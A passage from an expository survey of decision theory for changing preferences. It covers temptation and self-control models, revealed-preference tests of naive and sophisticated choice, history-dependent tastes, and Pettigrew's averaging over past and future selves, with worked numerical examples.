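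In period 1, the whole sequence is worth 2.2 − *g* to her if she will avoid the temptation and 2 − *g* if she will face it. So she wants *g* to be just large enough to make her avoid it in period 2. Choosing 0.51 gives her 1.69 and choosing 0.501 gives her 1.699, but choosing 0.5 gives her only 1.5, because she would then resist the temptation and so be willing to face it. There is no smallest number above 0.5, so she has no best choice.

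The example depends on what she does in period 3 when *g* is exactly 0.5 and she is indifferent. If she gave in, 0.5 would be the best choice. But Gul and Pesendorfer point out that any tie-breaking rule that depends only on past consumption would cause the same problem in other examples. They prove that no continuous, increasing, present-biased representation exists for four or more periods if the person always wants to bind herself over small differences in consumption.

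Peleg and Yaari treated the person in each period as a separate player in a game. To ensure that the game had a solution, they let her choice depend on her past options as well as her past consumption. Gul and Pesendorfer object that her behaviour can then change abruptly when her options change only slightly.

Their own solution is an approximation that lets her resist temptation at a cost. For a single later choice, the value of a menu becomes

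W(A) = the highest value in A of U(a) − k · (highest V in A − V(a)).

The expression in brackets is how much less tempting *a* is than the most tempting option, and *k* is the utility she loses by resisting each unit of temptation. Let salad have U = 10 and V = 0, and cake have U = 4 and V = 1. If *k* is 2, she chooses the salad and the menu is worth 8, which violates the no-compromise condition. If *k* is more than 6, she would lose more utility by resisting than she would gain by having salad instead of cake, so she chooses the cake and the menu is worth 4, as in Strotz's theory.

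With finitely many options, we can make *k* so large that she never resists. The new model then ranks every menu as the old one does, so we cannot tell the two apart from any finite set of observed choices. With continuous options, some temptations are always small enough to be worth resisting, which smooths out the jumps and ensures that a best choice exists.

Mathematicians are still looking for a satisfactory version of sophisticated choice in continuous time. Deciding when to open a bottle is an optimal stopping problem. According to *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026), the sophisticated solution works perfectly when there are finitely many dates, but it has several competing definitions in continuous time. The paper's own definition sometimes gives a different solution from Strotz's.

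### Several selves or one temptation

A woman puts her savings in an account that she can't withdraw from for a year, although an ordinary account pays the same interest. If she had chosen the ordinary account, she would have spent the money. Gul and Pesendorfer describe two rankings that would explain this behaviour.

| | When she chooses the account | When she could spend the money |
|---|---|---|
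| Several selves | locked and saved ∼ unlocked and saved ≻ unlocked and spent | unlocked and spent ≻ unlocked and saved ∼ locked and saved |
| Costly temptation | locked and saved ≻ unlocked and spent ≻ unlocked and saved | the same |

On the first account, she wants to save now and will want to spend later. Strotz extended this view, describing a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared such a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income from an estate each year, knowing that he will soon die and the next brother will take over. Schelling (1980) writes of people who behave as if they had two selves, for example, one who wants clean lungs and another who loves tobacco. As a boy, he tried to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He describes the warm boy who decided this and the boy who woke up later as two different boys.

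Gul and Pesendorfer prefer the second account, in which her ranking never changes. Money within reach tempts her so strongly that the effort of resisting would outweigh the benefit of saving. Once the money is available, spending it is her best choice, but she would be better off in both periods if it weren't available.

Her choices can't show which explanation is right. Both imply that she picks the locked account and that she would spend the money if she could. They differ on whether she is later glad that the money is locked. To find out from her choices, we would have to offer her the decision again later, but the offer would put the money within her reach and so tempt her.

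The disagreement matters for policy. Suppose a government requires people to lock away part of their savings. On the second account, the rule benefits her in both periods. Gul and Pesendorfer say we can tell whether a policy makes her better off just by asking whether she would vote for it when the government introduces it. On the first account, the rule benefits her earlier self but harms her later self, and we have to decide whose values count. The second account makes welfare much easier to judge, but that is no evidence that it is true. What she says or feels about the lock a few months later might be some evidence, though revealed preference theory does not use evidence of that kind.

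### Testing for foresight without seeing plans

Most data contain neither rankings of menus nor plans. If someone planned to save half her income but saved a tenth, her bank statement shows only the tenth. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) studies what we can learn from such records.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid first criticise a test that Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford proposed in 2021 for sophisticated consumers with a present bias. The test checks conditions that must hold if no small change in spending would help the consumer. In Afriat's theorem, conditions of this kind are enough to guarantee that some utility function fits the data. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that they aren't enough here, because a record of consumption can satisfy them even if no sophisticated consumer would have produced it. For example,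 if consumption costs 8, 2 and 1 in three successive periods, any amounts consumed will pass the test. The test can also mislead us about how patient a consumer is.

Exact tests are possible if we see a person choose from several sets of options. Suppose there are two cafés, and only one of them has cake each day.

| | Café A | Café B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | soup, salad | soup, salad, cake |
| Tuesday | soup, salad, cake | soup, salad |

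One customer goes to A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and has soup both times. She can't be naive, because her preference between the meals she planned would have to reverse overnight. The meal she planned to eat at A on Monday was also available there on Tuesday, and the meal she planned to eat at B on Tuesday was also available there on Monday. But she could be sophisticated, and avoid the café with cake because she knows she would eat it.

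Another customer goes to the café with cake on both days but has soup both times. She could be naive, and plan to have cake each day but change her mind once she sits down. But she can't be sophisticated. On Monday she had soup at B when she could have had salad or cake, so she should have expected to have soup there on Tuesday too. By choosing A on Tuesday, she revealed that she preferred soup at A to soup at B. By the same reasoning, her choice on Monday revealed the opposite.

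Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that general versions of these two arguments give exact tests of naive and sophisticated choice, provided that the person's first decision is different each time. But a failed test rules out only the model it tests. The second customer might be like Kreps's diner, unsure whether she will want cake and keen to have the option, which would make her neither naive nor sophisticated in their sense.

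### Tastes that depend on past consumption

Tastes may also change because of what a person has consumed. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, starts from a single ranking of histories, each paired with a plan for the future. The ranking can compare the same plan after two different histories, such as a quiet evening after a happy year and after a traumatic one.

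One of Haskell's axioms is that a person always agrees with her future self. If she would prefer one continuation to another whatever happens next, she already prefers it. Her taste for coffee may grow with every cup, but she takes this into account from the start and never regrets a plan. Nora's case is different because her later preference conflicts with her earlier one.

A complete history quickly becomes too long to use. Haskell therefore merges two histories if the person's present circumstances are the same in both, she is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any further step they share. The result is the smallest memory that can account for her preferences. If how much she wants coffee depends only on how many cups she drank last week, we can ignore which days she drank them. Under further conditions, Haskell can divide this memory into a part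 that affects her beliefs and a part that affects her tastes. For example, someone who once got food poisoning from oysters may think them more dangerous, like them less, or both.

Nobody can choose her own past, so we can't observe all the comparisons that Haskell's ranking requires. Purchases alone support weaker conclusions. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead* (2026) develops an Afriat-style test for consumers whose tastes depend on what they consumed one period earlier. If a purchase record passes, it is consistent with some concave utility function and discount factor. A record may fail because the consumer's habits last longer than one period, or because the researcher treated a taste as fixed when it grows with exposure, such as a liking for nutty flavours.

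### The ranking that still has to stay the same

These theorems allow later tastes to differ from present ones, but each still assumes that some ranking stays fixed while we observe it. Haskell assumes a single fixed ranking of histories and plans. Echenique and Tserenjigmid allow the café's customer one ranking when she sets out and another when she orders, but neither may change from Monday to Tuesday. For Kreps and for Gul and Pesendorfer, the person's present ranking of menus must stay fixed.

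A ranking of menus is harder to collect than a ranking of options. Ten dishes make 45 pairs of dishes, but 1,023 menus and more than half a million pairs of menus. Asking about more than a few of those pairs takes time, during which a person's expectations about her own behaviour may change more easily than her tastes.

Suppose a dieter prefers salad to cake throughout. On Monday she feels weak and expects to choose cake if it is on the menu, so {salad, cake} is only as good to her as {cake}. On Tuesday she feels confident, so {salad, cake} is as good to her as {salad}. Her preferences satisfy the no-compromise condition on both days. On Monday she tells an interviewer that she prefers {salad} to {salad, cake}, and on Tuesday that she prefers {salad, cake} to {cake}. Together her answers rank {salad, cake} strictly between {salad} and {cake}. The interviewer concludes that she expects to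 resist the cake with an effort, although on Monday she expected to eat it and on Tuesday she expected to need no effort.

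## Choosing when the choice will change one's values

Nora's priorities changed with the date, whatever she did with her port, but sometimes the choice itself changes what a person wants. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the example of someone deciding whether to adopt a child. At the moment he would rather spend his free time seeing his friends and helping to run an evening club for disabled adults. But he knows that if he adopts, he will come to love the child and prefer life as a parent. His utilities might be as follows, with numbers invented for illustration.

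| | By his present values | By a parent's values |
|---|---|---|
| Stay childless | 7 | 3 |
| Adopt | 4 | 9 |

Expected utility theory doesn't specify which column he should use. Asking which choice he would be glad of doesn't help, because he would be glad of either. He will keep his present values if he stays childless and have a parent's values if he adopts.

Emigration can raise the same difficulty. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they join. Someone who dislikes a country's way of life may therefore expect to prefer it once she lives there.

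When a dieter gives in to cake, most of us side with his earlier plan. Pettigrew suggests we do so partly because the new preference soon passes. The values someone acquires by becoming a parent may last for the rest of his life, so we can't dismiss them as a lapse.

### Big decisions and transformative experiences

In *Big Decisions* (2017, first published in 2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics. Newton's laws work for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies, and she thinks decision theory likewise works only for middle-sized decisions. A shopper in front of identical boxes of corn flakes, for example, faces a small decision. She just picks one, and it would be a mistake to deliberate (Oxford University Press, 2021).

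A big decision transforms the person who makes it and is hard to reverse. Ullmann-Margalit calls making one knowingly "opting". The earlier essay *Opting* contrasts this with converting and drifting. Someone might drift into emigration by repeatedly extending a six-month posting, without ever deciding to leave home for good.

The philosopher L. A. Paul approaches such choices through the experiences they lead to. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, separates two problems in Paul's work, which arise from two kinds of experience. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. It is *personally* transformative if it changes something central to who she is, such as her values. Tasting durian for the first time is epistemically transformative but unlikely to change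 anyone's values.

A person can also know that her values will change without facing any unfamiliar experience. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri 2022) discusses Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He would like to sign, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. His difficulty comes from this change in preference, not from uncertainty about what owning a portrait is like.

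Becoming a parent usually involves both problems. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul claims that people who have never had a child can't make an informed choice about having one by imagining what it would be like and assigning values to what they imagine. She doesn't claim there that nobody can rationally decide to have a child.

Pettigrew replies by treating a person's unknown future utilities as part of the state of the world, as he did for people who had never tasted Vegemite. The man could estimate from other parents' experience how likely he is to end up with each possible utility function. Paul rightly objects that averages don't tell an individual how he would change, but they may still be enough for a reasonable probability, just as a mountaineer can use weather records without knowing tomorrow's weather.

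Maden (2024) describes Paul's own proposal as asking whether discovering a path is worth it for the sake of the revelation. This might help someone who doesn't know what parenthood is like. But even if the man knew every number in the table for certain, he would still have to choose which column to use. The proposal helps less with this conflict of values, because the wish to discover is one of his present values, and as a parent he might think curiosity a poor reason to adopt.

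### What stays fixed while preferences change

Some theorists have tried to model how preferences change. Such a model must hold something fixed, because otherwise any later preference ranking could follow any earlier one.

Richard Bradley works within Jeffrey's theory, which assigns a probability and a desirability to every proposition. Suppose a woman comes to find living abroad more attractive, and its desirability rises from 4 to 7. On Bradley's account, the differences in desirability among the ways of living abroad stay the same, and so do their probabilities given that she lives abroad. If living abroad by the sea was 1 point more desirable than living abroad in general, it still is, so its desirability rises from 5 to 8.

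We can then work out how her other preferences change. Suppose a job gives her an even chance of living abroad or at home, home has a desirability of 5, and the job matters to her in no other way. The job's desirability rises from 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 to 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.

The model takes the initial change, from 4 to 7, as given and calculates its consequences. It fails if moving abroad also changes how much she cares about the sea. We could repair it by starting from separate changes for "abroad by the sea" and "abroad inland". But if we divide the possibilities finely enough, nothing remains fixed and the model fits any change.

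The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List explain changes in preference by changes in the reasons that motivate a person. At any time, only some properties of her options matter to her. Suppose one job is interesting and another leaves more time for family. Before she has a child, she cares only about how interesting a job is, so she prefers the first. Afterwards she also cares about family time, and she prefers the second.

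Dietrich and List assume that she is indifferent between options with the same motivating properties. They also assume that when new properties begin to motivate her, her ranking of any two options that lack those properties stays the same. They prove that, if her possible sets of motivating properties are suitably varied, one fixed ranking of combinations of properties determines her preferences whichever properties motivate her. In the example, she has always ranked family time above interest, and interest above having neither, but family time did not previously motivate her.

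This resembles Stigler and Becker's account, in which tastes stay fixed and skills change. It has the testable consequence that she must go back to preferring the interesting job if family time stops motivating her. But it can't describe someone who is motivated by the same two properties throughout and comes to weigh them differently. According to Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change*, it also doesn't cover people who gain a preference where they had none.

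Strohmaier and Messerli regard preferences as mental states that cause choices, and propose to judge a model by whether it describes these states and not just changes in behaviour. They point out that a model may require preferences to be transitive, so that one change forces others. Suppose Lane prefers Bowie to Britney Spears and Spears to the Bee Gees, and then comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie. She must change at least one of the other two preferences. Noticing an inconsistency might also cause a preference to change. In such a model, the requirement of coherence stays fixed, but any particular preference can change. Coherence alone predicts little, since three strict rankings of the musicians put the Bee Gees above Bowie, and Lane could adopt any of them.

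Even a perfect model of this kind would show the man only what he would want after adopting, not how much that should count now.

### The search for a single standard

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of his 2019 book, Pettigrew (2018) considers three ways to find one set of utilities for choices that will change the chooser's values, and rejects them all.

On the first view, a person's utilities never really change. For example, someone may prefer lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to bring her a tub on Friday, she should ask for chocolate. Pettigrew agrees that her values needn't have changed, because she wants the pleasure of eating on both days.

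It is harder to say what the man wants both before and after he adopts. He might always want to get whatever he wants at the time, but that standard counts against some choices that seem perfectly reasonable. Suppose a novelist longs to have finished her book the whole time she is writing it and stops caring once it is done. She never gets what she wants at the time, so the standard counts against writing the book.

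The standard also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Suppose Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values independence, which the conservation job would partly give her. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity, and the job would suit her new values slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones. The standard therefore requires her to join the police, however much her values would change. Under this standard, anyone should acquire whatever values are easiest to satisfy.

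A second proposal, which Pettigrew finds in Ullmann-Margalit's work, is that the man should also assign utilities to having particular utilities. He may prefer a childless life but wish he were the sort of person who wanted children. In that case, the proposal implies that he should adopt. But this wish can change too. A man who is content to prefer a childless life may be equally content to prefer parenthood once he is a parent. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the wish should prevail. Someone who enjoys spy novels but wishes he enjoyed Virginia Woolf could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish.

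The third proposal treats a person's values as beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Effie, who is 20, thinks two views of a soldier's life are equally likely to be true. A soldier's life is worth 9 on one view and 1 on the other, and civilian life is worth 5 on both. Since 9 and 1 average 5, she is indifferent about enlisting. She knows that by 30 she will be 90 per cent confident in one of the two views. She will then value a soldier's life at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks these two values equally likely, and they average 5, so her present values already take her later ones into account.

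Unlike Effie, Fernando knows which way his opinion will move. But if values are beliefs, the conflict between his present and later opinions is a question about evidence. He can still ask whether he will be better informed in retirement, and weigh his later opinion accordingly.

Pettigrew accepts some objective facts about value, for example that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratched finger. But he objects that this proposal needs far too many of them, including facts about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band and exactly how much better.

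### Averaging over one's selves

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. If the world is in state s, the utility of an option is

w₁ · U₁ + … + wₙ · Uₙ,

where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that her selves in that state give to the outcome, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. She then calculates expected utility as usual, with her present probabilities.

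Pettigrew gives Aneri the following utilities.

| | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation | 5 | 5 |

If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w, the police job is worth 3w + 10(1 − w) and the conservation job is worth 5. She should join the police if w is below 5/7. As a police officer she would give the conservation job a utility of only 1, but this number plays no part in the calculation because she won't have a police officer's values if she chooses conservation.

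She averages utilities but not probabilities because, in Pettigrew's view, her selves share an aim in their beliefs but not in their values. They are all trying to believe what is true, so she can treat their opinions as evidence and then rely on her own best estimate. But if she used only her present utilities, her other selves could complain that she had ignored theirs.

She also can't just combine her selves' rankings by majority vote. If three selves rank careers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is then circular, even though each self's preferences are transitive. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few apparently reasonable conditions and avoid all such defects. His result doesn't apply to averaging, because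 averaging also uses the strength of each self's preferences.

Outcomes must be described in enough detail that their utilities don't depend on beliefs. Suppose a woman's future self would assign a utility of 6 to adopting an outgoing child and −2 to adopting a shy one, and would be certain, out of parental optimism, that her child was outgoing. If "I adopt" is treated as a single outcome, the future self assigns it 6. But if the woman now thinks the two temperaments equally likely and treats them as separate outcomes, the future self's contribution averages 2. Pettigrew therefore requires each outcome's description to include everything that any of her selves cares about.

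Pettigrew distinguishes what a person values at one time from the utilities she should use to decide. Some would say the distinction is unnecessary, because her present utilities already reflect how much she cares about what she will want later. Pettigrew agrees that this would be so on the preference-first conception of utility, but he rejects that conception.

### How much weight each self should have

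Pettigrew finds few rational requirements on the weights, but he discusses several considerations that might guide them.

Gratitude to past selves can be a reason to give weight to values one no longer holds. Blandine spent years practising music, and studied hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to become a physicist. Now, on the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to give any weight to desires one no longer has. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's past selves made sacrifices that earned her the university place, so she may reasonably give their wishes some weight, as a woman might consider the wishes of a dead grandmother who had worked to educate her.

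Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, Pettigrew also suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of our memories, beliefs and values. He doesn't think rationality requires equal weights, since they could let distant selves in whom a person hardly recognises herself control her decisions.

Burri objects that a theory with such flexible weights gives little guidance. Suppose giving to charity is worth 10 to Fernando now and 0 in retirement, and the portraits are worth 0 now and 6 in retirement. He should sign the agreement if he gives his present self a weight above 3/8 and refuse if he gives it less, and the formal theory allows either.

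Connectedness favours Fernando's present self and so favours charity. But Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits, although we might think her later values morally better. Burri accepts that Pettigrew's theory could let her give more weight to morally better values, but the guidance would then come from a moral judgement that the theory doesn't supply. Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book, and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

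Under the theory, the question Fernando has to answer is whether his present values deserve more than 3/8 of the weight. This is useful only if the 3/8 threshold is meaningful, which depends on how he measured his utilities.

Weights that favour the present self also change as time passes. Suppose Fernando always gives 2/3 of the weight to the self who is choosing. Today charity is worth about 6.7 and the portraits 2, but in retirement charity will be worth about 3.3 and the portraits 4. If the agreement weren't binding, he might pay a small fee to sign it now and another to cancel it later, like the man who bought back his guitar. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has argued against Parfit that caring less about less connected selves is irrational because it can lead to losses of this kind.

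Pettigrew denies that someone is irrational just because she could suffer such a loss. In his example, a woman prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* when asked in the morning but one for *In the Heights* when asked in the afternoon, so a friend with both tickets could get her to pay twice. She would have avoided the loss if she had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if the friend had offered her a choice only in the morning, that fixed preference would have given her the ticket she actually wanted less that morning. No fixed preference would serve her better in every situation, judged by both her morning and her afternoon preferences. She may still have planned badly, though, if she foresaw the change.

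Fernando could avoid the problem by using the same weights all his life. If his utilities are comparable across times, his selves would then share a single utility function, and his choices would again fit one ranking. But this stability would come from his decision to keep the weights fixed, and his tastes would still change.

### Putting utilities from different times on one scale

With equal weights, Fernando should choose charity, which is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5, over the portraits, which are worth (0 + 6)/2 = 3. But the uniqueness result for expected utility lets us double all his retirement utilities without changing the preferences they represent. Charity is still worth 5, but the portraits are now worth (0 + 12)/2 = 6, so he should choose the portraits.

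Doubling the later scale has the same effect on the decision as keeping the original scale and giving the retired Fernando twice as much weight as the present one. With those unequal weights, charity is worth 10/3 and the portraits 4, again a ratio of 5 to 6. We therefore can't say what equal weights mean until we have a common scale. The husband's bets on his wife's operation raised the same difficulty, with probabilities in place of weights.

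Fernando needs only a common unit. If we add 4 to all his retirement utilities, both options gain 2 and the decision stays the same. Aneri also needs a common zero, because each option would give her a different future self. With equal weights, the police job is worth 6.5 and the conservation job 5. If we subtract 4 from every utility on the future police officer's scale, the police job is worth (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, which makes the conservation job the better option.

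Pettigrew examines several ways to fix a common scale, mostly borrowed from work on comparing different people's utilities. In the economist John Harsanyi's method, one person imagines being in each position and ranks lotteries over the positions. The man would ask whether it is worse to be himself now and lose his job, or to be a parent whose child loses a job. His answers would put both sets of utilities on one scale. But if Paul is right, the man can't imagine being a parent well enough to answer.

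The *zero-one rule* gives each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. If charity and the portraits were the only outcomes, each would be best for one Fernando and worst for the other, and equal weights would produce a tie. But suppose the retired Fernando also thinks of a horrible outcome, as far below charity as the portraits are above it. His scale then gives the horrible outcome 0, charity 0.5 and the portraits 1. The overall value of charity is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and that of the portraits is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so charity wins. It shouldn't win just because the retired Fernando has thought of something horrible that neither choice could bring about.

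We could instead look for something whose value has stayed the same. Suppose Fernando has always preferred chocolate ice cream to vanilla by the same amount. If the gap between them is 1 on his present scale and 0.5 on his retirement scale, we should double the values on the retirement scale, which makes the portraits the better choice. The moral philosopher Jacob Ross proposed this kind of method for comparing moral theories.

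The method doesn't work for Aneri, even if she says that joining the police wouldn't change how much she values chocolate ice cream. The outcome "I eat chocolate ice cream" includes the rest of her life, and after joining she would value a life in the police more than she does now. At most, the *difference* in value between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, which fixes the unit of the scale but not its zero.

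Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in value over time with differences in value at one time. The police job is worth 3 to Aneri now. Suppose unemployment is worth −4, so the gap between them is 7. If she judges that her valuation of the police job would rise by exactly that much, the job would be worth 10 to her future self. A second judgement of this kind, about another outcome, would fix both the zero and the unit of her future utility scale.

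Aneri only has to compare differences in strength between desires, not measure the absolute strength of any desire. But one of these differences is between how much she wants something now and how much she will want it later, which is the kind of comparison we were trying to justify. This comparison is also easier to make after she has joined the police, when she can remember what the job used to mean to her. When she decides, she has to rely on people who have already joined, and their memories of their old values may be unreliable.

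We can't test her judgement by looking at her choices, since rescaling her later utilities wouldn't change what she would choose at either time, but we might be able to use other evidence. Pettigrew thinks stronger desires tend to cause stronger hopes and greater disappointment, so we could look at how she reacts to setbacks before and after joining. This would let us roughly compare her earlier and later utilities, but only if her general tendency to feel disappointed stayed the same.

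### When the risk of changing matters in itself

Putting two sets of utilities on a common scale requires each set to be accurate. Pettigrew uses the standard gamble to measure them. Randell argues that this method gives the wrong results for many transformative choices, because the risk may be part of what makes an experience valuable.

Suppose a mountaineer values reaching a summit largely because the climb could go wrong. Her utilities are 0 for an injury, 4 for reaching the summit by a perfectly safe route, 5 for staying at home and 10 for reaching the summit after a dangerous climb. The dangerous climb carries a one in five risk of injury. An interviewer who asks how much she values "reaching the summit for certain" will record 4. He will then calculate the climb's expected utility as 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 and predict that she will stay at home. Its expected utility for her is 0.8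 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than the 5 she gets from staying at home, so she climbs.

An obvious reply is to describe the outcome as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Randell objects that the interviewer would still have to offer that outcome for certain, and a climb that is certain to succeed isn't dangerous. The reply also makes risk part of the outcome, although the standard theory values a chance only for its possible outcomes. Randell doubts that the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives people's attitudes to risk a separate role, would help, since it also measures the value of outcomes apart from their risks.

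But the interviewer could offer the mountaineer a guaranteed attempt, even though nobody can guarantee that she will succeed. If she is indifferent between the attempt and an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome, with an injury otherwise, the attempt has a utility of 8, including whatever the danger adds. However, he can't use this number to value a climb with a one in ten risk, because the danger would add a different amount. He would need a new measurement for each level of risk, which would make the standard gamble much less useful.

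Randell extends the argument to risks of value change. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues, and she may later be proud of having stayed committed when she might not have. Randell thinks the job would be less valuable to the teacher without that risk, but grants that it would be objectively better if there were no risk.

We could ask the teacher whether she would accept a guarantee that she will never become jaded. If she would, the risk is just a chance of a bad outcome, which the ordinary calculation can handle. Any pride she would take in staying enthusiastic can be included in the description of the good outcome. If she would refuse because the guarantee would spoil the achievement, she is like the mountaineer, and the interviewer has to measure the job with its risks included. Some people may feel this way about teaching or emigration, but Randell offers little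 evidence that most do. Randell also accepts that someone who marries a long-standing partner may face few such risks, and that the dangers a child will face only make parenthood worse.
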